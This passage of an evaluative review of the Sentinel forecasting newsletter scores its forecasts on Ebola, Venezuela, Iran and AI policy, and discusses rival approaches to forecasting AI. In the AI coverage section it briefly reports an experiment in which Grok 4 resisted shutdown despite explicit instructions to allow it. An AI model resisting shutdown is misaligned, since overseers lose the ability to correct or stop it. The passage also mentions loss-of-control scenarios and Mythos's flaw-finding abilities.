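Ebola deaths by the end of June were probably below 870, the lower bound of Sentinel's interval. Sentinel reported 360 deaths in Congo on 27 June, and Global.health (2026), a project that tracks individual cases, counted 494 confirmed deaths across three countries by 4 July. The reported total at the end of June was therefore probably a little over 400, less than half the lower bound. By then the published totals covered mostly confirmed cases, so a count that included all suspected deaths would have been higher. Imperial College London estimated that true infections in mid-May were 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported cases, according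 to an ECDC review of outbreak models. If deaths at the end of June were undercounted to the same degree, the real total would have been between about 500 and 1,000, and only the top of that range is above 870.

The year-end interval will probably contain the actual death toll. WHO (2026) reported 2,128 deaths in Congo by 13 August, and Global.health had 5,572 confirmed deaths by 14 November. If deaths keep growing at that rate, there will be about 9,000 by the end of December. The team deserves credit for seeing in May, when there were a little over 200 suspected deaths, that thousands were likely. But the top of its interval is 57 times the bottom, and a range that wide is difficult to use for planning, even though it is likely to include the outcome.

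For comparison, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published projections on 5 June. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated three months of spread under different assumptions about how many people had already died and how many patients health workers would isolate. In the results quoted by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026), the simulations typically reached at least 10,000 cases and 2,000 deaths by 22 August if workers isolated half of the patients or fewer and the virus spread more easily than the middle estimate. Deaths passed 2,000 by mid-August, but confirmed cases stood at 4,566.

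These projections are more useful than Sentinel's intervals to someone running a response, because they show how much isolating patients could achieve. Unlike the projections, Sentinel's forecasts give probabilities, which makes them easier to check and easier to use for someone who only wants to know how bad things will get.

Two more of the team's Ebola forecasts run to the end of 2026. On 1 June it gave a 55% (35% to 70%) chance of more than 20,000 confirmed and suspected cases. Global.health had 11,407 confirmed cases in mid-November, and at the pace since August there would be about 18,000 by the end of the year, so whether the total passes 20,000 could well depend on the number of suspected cases. The team also gave a 68% (50% to 85%) chance of more than ten recorded cases in the US and Europe. In mid-November, Global.health's list included France, but not the US or any other European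 country.

### Eleven forecasts scored

Eight of the questions on Venezuela and Iran have results clear enough to score, though two of those results depend on how a term is defined. The team forecast three of the eight questions twice, so there are eleven forecasts in all.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites by end of April 2025 | 36%, then 15% | No | 0.13, then 0.02 |
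| US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December 2025 | 61%, then 52% | No | 0.37, then 0.27 |
| US military attack on Venezuela before 2026 | 71% | No, unless the CIA strike counts | 0.50 (or 0.08) |
| Maduro out of power by end of March 2026 | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |
| US strike on Iran before April 2026 | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |
| US and Israel end hostilities with Iran by 21 April 2026 | 20% | No, unless the truce counts | 0.04 (or 0.64) |
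| At least 1,000 US troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026 | 66%, then 39% | No | 0.44, then 0.15 |
| Hormuz traffic at 60% of pre-war level by 1 June 2026 | 38% | No | 0.14 |

The average score is 0.21, a little worse than Sentinel's published score. It falls to 0.17 if the CIA strike counts as a military attack. If the strike doesn't count but the truce counts as the end of hostilities, the average rises to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time. These two decisions about wording therefore affect the average more than changing the forecasts by a few percentage points would.

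The team's eleven forecasts averaged 49%, but only two of the events happened. The team seems to have expected events to move faster than they did, and the 71% for Venezuela fits that pattern because the attack came three days late. But this is weak evidence of a general bias. Nearly all the questions depended on what Trump would decide, and several were about the same war, so one different decision in Washington could have changed several results. The questions are also among the most uncertain the team asks. A fair test of calibration would need every forecast the team has made, including those for the many unlikely events that did not happen.

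Sentinel sometimes reminds readers of its old forecasts. In April 2026, after Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election, Sempere recalled that the team had given him a 56% chance of losing. The late June issue mentions that the team put the chance of John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, being convicted at 90% eight months before he pleaded guilty. It also mentions a 66% chance that Alex Bores, a New York politician, would lose a primary, which he did. Sentinel's own example from its first year is mpox, which the team expected the WHO to declare an international emergency, as it did in August 2024.

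## How the newsletter covers AI

The Roundup's section on technology and AI covers almost anything that might change how powerful AI systems become or who controls them. In early November 2025, for example, Sentinel reported that Anduril, an American arms maker, was testing the use of language models to control killer drones, and that two US states had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The issue also mentioned an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Grok 4 was the most likely of the tested models to resist a shutdown, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Sentinel's only AI forecast that week was on whether Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China.

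Other items are about money and lawsuits. In October 2025, Sentinel's *Gaza ceasefire agreed, Trump threatens 100% tariffs on China, OpenAI subpoena controversy* (2025) listed OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups and its deal with the chipmaker AMD among the top items. That summer, Sentinel had given a 68% chance that a case against Anthropic over pirated books would reach a jury. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.46. The team had also given a 1.1% chance that the trial would put Anthropic out of business by the end of 2026. In June 2026, the forecasters gave a 35% chance (20% to 51%) that Anthropic would be worth at least 50% more than OpenAI a year later.

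A company's valuation is a weak warning sign by itself. It matters mainly because it affects which company can afford to build the most powerful models, but Sentinel doesn't say whether that is why it forecasts valuations.

### Mythos, GPT-5.5 and the White House

The biggest AI story of spring 2026 began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave large technology and security firms access so they could use it for defence. In the 13 April issue, Sempere reported Anthropic's statement that Mythos had already found thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems.

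He also gave the example of a flaw that researchers, with Anthropic's help, had found in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to secure their connections. When wolfSSL verified a certain kind of digital signature, it didn't check that two numbers in the signature were within the permitted range. An attacker could therefore forge anyone's signature on any message using only public information.

That week, the team forecast how soon such abilities would spread. On average, the forecasters expected an open-source model as capable as Mythos on 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Anyone can download an open-source model, so its developer can't take it back if criminals start using it. The team didn't say how it would judge whether a model was as capable as Mythos.

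In the 27 April issue, Sentinel noted reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had expected six to 18 months to pass before another developer released a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but OpenAI released one within a few weeks.

The evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three of ten. No model before Mythos had completed it. The difference is too small to show which model is better, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of other hacking exercises. GPT-5.5 was also already available to the public, unlike Mythos.

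In its 11 May issue, Sentinel reported that the White House was considering an order that would require government review of new models before release. Two weeks later, Trump held back from signing an order that would only have encouraged companies to submit their models.

In June the government intervened anyway, one model at a time. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic announced on 12 June that the government had ordered it to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff in the US. On 26 June OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to *AISN #76*.

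In its late June issue, Sentinel argued that the restriction on OpenAI made it more likely that the similar, earlier order on Fable reflected a real security concern. The government had been in conflict with Anthropic for months, so the Fable order alone could have been a form of punishment. This inference is sensible, and readers wouldn't get it from either news story alone.

The restrictions did not last long. The government removed the export controls on Fable around the start of July (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Fortune), and GPT-5.6 opened to the public on 9 July (AI Safety Newsletter, *AISN #77*).

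In the May summaries, the team had asked whether OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.5 because of cyberattacks and whether Washington would regulate every frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced models). It had not asked whether the government would block a single company's model. By late June, the forecasters had adapted by writing a new question that excluded any model under US export controls.

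### The AI forecasts so far

| Question | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US permits Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips (B30A or B300) directly to China | 34% (20% to 50%) | Before 1 May 2026 | Probably no |
| Executive order or law regulates the release of all new models from frontier laboratories | 32% (27% to 40%) | 3 November 2026 | Probably no |
| Anthropic releases a public model that beats Mythos Preview on more than half of the examined benchmarks "including the words 'agentic' and 'coding'" | 73% (51% to 90%) | Before 2027 | Probably yes |
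| OpenAI makes GPT-5.5 unavailable to the public because of its use in cyberattacks | 7% (5% to 8%) | Before 2027 | Open |
| US and China announce an AI arrangement that states or clearly implies mutual commitments, expectations, rules or norms | 21% (15% to 35%) | Before 2027 | Open |
| US publicly supports an international AI body with a role like the IAEA's that includes China | 8.7% (5% to 15%) | Before 2027 | Open |
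| A model with a score above 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is public worldwide, free of US export controls | 65% (59% to 70%) | Before 2027 | Open |

Blackwell is a family of Nvidia chips for training and running AI. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip, but said Blackwell was not part of the deal. There is no sign that he changed his mind before May, so the forecast probably scores 0.12.

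The question about regulation is harder to judge. Trump did eventually sign an executive order on AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten calling the order's 30-day review period a "reasonable compromise". Kahn (2026) went further in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, arguing that the US now had a licensing system for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it.

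But the question required regulation of all new models from frontier laboratories, and the government seems to have relied on requests and individual orders. In late June, Sentinel reported that the White House was pressing Meta to agree to reviews, which suggests they were not compulsory. On a strict reading, the answer is no and the 32% forecast scores 0.10. If Kahn's unofficial licensing system counted as regulation, the answer would be yes and the score would be 0.46.

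The outcome of the 73% forecast depends on which benchmarks someone counts. Anthropic usually labels rows in its results tables with phrases like "agentic coding", where an AI system does a programming task by itself, and the forecasters probably had those labels in mind. Only a few rows in a table would qualify, so a single result could decide the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #172*, called Fable 5 a "Mythos-class model" that the public could now use. A model in that class might not beat Mythos Preview on most of the tests, but Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Fable. If the answer is yes, the forecast would score 0.07.

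The 7% for GPT-5.5 is the chance that OpenAI withdraws the model because of cyberattacks, not the chance of serious misuse. If criminals used GPT-5.5 in a major attack and OpenAI responded by blocking certain requests, the question would still resolve as no. It would also resolve as no if OpenAI retired the model because it had a better one.

The two questions on diplomacy followed talks between the US and China in May. The first is broad, since an arrangement would count even if it only implied shared expectations about military AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement of roughly that kind in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The second is much harder to meet, since the US would have to support an AI agency similar to the IAEA (the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites), with China as a member.

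### Why the deadlines are so close

Most of these questions had deadlines less than nine months away, which reflects Sempere's doubts about forecasting AI any further ahead. In his history of the project, he writes that he is confident AI will eventually "be a big deal", but that the specific shape it will take seems much less certain. He also says he developed some scepticism about "AI doom", the idea that AI will destroy humanity.

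In their fundraising memo, Sur and Sempere used this to argue for Sentinel's method. Sentinel starts with particular events, such as new uses of autonomous drones or Reddit reports of people whose delusions involve a chatbot, and generalizes from them. They compared this method with three others.

Two research groups, Epoch AI and METR, measure trends in what AI can do. Sur and Sempere called this work immensely valuable in some futures but too brittle in many others. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated how long skilled people need for the tasks that AI can complete about half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the pace has quickened since the paper was published. Knowing about a steady trend like this can be valuable because it lets readers plan for more capable models before they know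 which company will release one or when.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to get good forecasts from experts and superforecasters. Sur and Sempere objected that its academic publications take months or years, which may be too slow in a crisis, and said they preferred working things out themselves to polling experts. But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute tries to find out where informed people disagree and why. Ezra Karger and colleagues described a large tournament with this aim in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

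A later check of the tournament's short-term questions found that superforecasters had given AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists about 9%. AI reached that standard in 2025. This is relevant to Sentinel because several of its forecasters are superforecasters, and skill at judging wars and elections may not carry over to AI.

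Sur and Sempere were most critical of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios. Its best-known one, *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the results. Sur and Sempere argued that such reasoning has a poor record when it depends on many steps. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten happening is only about 11%. They also thought something outside the scenario was very likely to interfere. For example, public anger about data centres' water use might slow AI down, much as public worry ended nuclear power in Germany.

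Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not expect to get everything right. They compared their scenario to a military exercise about a war over Taiwan, which can be useful even if the war never happens that way. Writing out a whole story also helped them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. That is a good answer to Sur and Sempere's objection, because Sempere's main worry about forecasting AI is also choosing the right question. A scenario that included a government order against one company's model might have prompted Sentinel's team to ask about such an order before June.

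The Roundup already borrows from these groups. One of its open questions uses Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. When the *AI 2027* team updated its forecasts in April 2026, Sempere published the Sentinel team's own estimate for superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans. The estimate ranged from 2028 to 2050, with a median that he later corrected to 2031. It assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down and that no catastrophe would get in the way, so it isn't a forecast of when superintelligence will actually arrive.

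### Risks that develop slowly

A weekly newsletter is better suited to events that happen on a particular day, such as a model release or an executive order, than to harms that grow over years. In September 2025, Ivan Vendrov told Sur that people might form close relationships with AI companions designed to keep their attention. He also said that nobody knew whether the systems that choose what people see online had made politics more polarised, because the companies keep the data to themselves. It is hard to write a forecasting question with a deadline about a change that nobody is measuring.

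Sur's long interviews partly answer this objection. In October 2025, Sur and three forecasters interviewed Paul Scharre for an hour and a half about how AI might change military command over the next 15 to 30 years. Scharre thought that armed forces usually gain more from learning to use a technology well than from having it first. He made an exception for hacking, where a 12-month lead could matter a lot. This exception helps explain the later alarm about Mythos.

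The team is also limited by its reliance on public information, because reading millions of articles a week won't reveal a model that only its developer knows about. In a reaction to Trump's order quoted by Transformer, Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. By August, Anthropic had another model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" in high-stakes situations.

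Longer deadlines would not solve all of this. One reader complained that a forecast about the government's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic ran to the end of 2027, which they thought was the wrong timeline given the uncertainty in the meantime. For slow risks, the team could ask the same few questions every three months and publish the changes. Readers would learn more from seeing a superintelligence estimate move from, say, 2031 to 2029 than from a single estimate.

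### A forecaster who works for a campaign group

Tolga Bilge's job at ControlAI raises a different concern, because his name is on the May issues that contain the forecasts on federal regulation and US-China agreements. Sentinel discloses the connection in its fundraising memo, and it lists an AI policy researcher at ControlAI among the people on its Substack. But someone who reads only the emails could easily miss it.

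His effect on the numbers is probably small. The estimates for federal regulation ran from 27% to 40%. If five people answered and the aggregate were a plain mean, changing one answer from 27% to 40% would raise the aggregate by only 2.6 percentage points. A forecaster could have more influence over which stories the team covers and what it asks about them.

The April issues show little sign of one-sided selection. In the 20 April issue, Sempere linked to a ControlAI post as his source for Trump's view that the government should have AI safeguards, when a link to the interview itself would have been better. But the week before, he reported a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that the attacker appeared to have taken part in discussions about AI safety, which a newsletter that wanted to protect the AI safety movement might have left out.

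The political balance that Sur and Sempere emphasise helps with partisan subjects but does little to prevent bias on AI, since people on the left and right can be equally worried about it. Sempere's own scepticism about AI doom is a better counterweight. He has also worked as a consultant for major AI companies, which could bias him in the other direction. Disclosing who works for whom beneath the relevant forecasts would let readers judge both connections.
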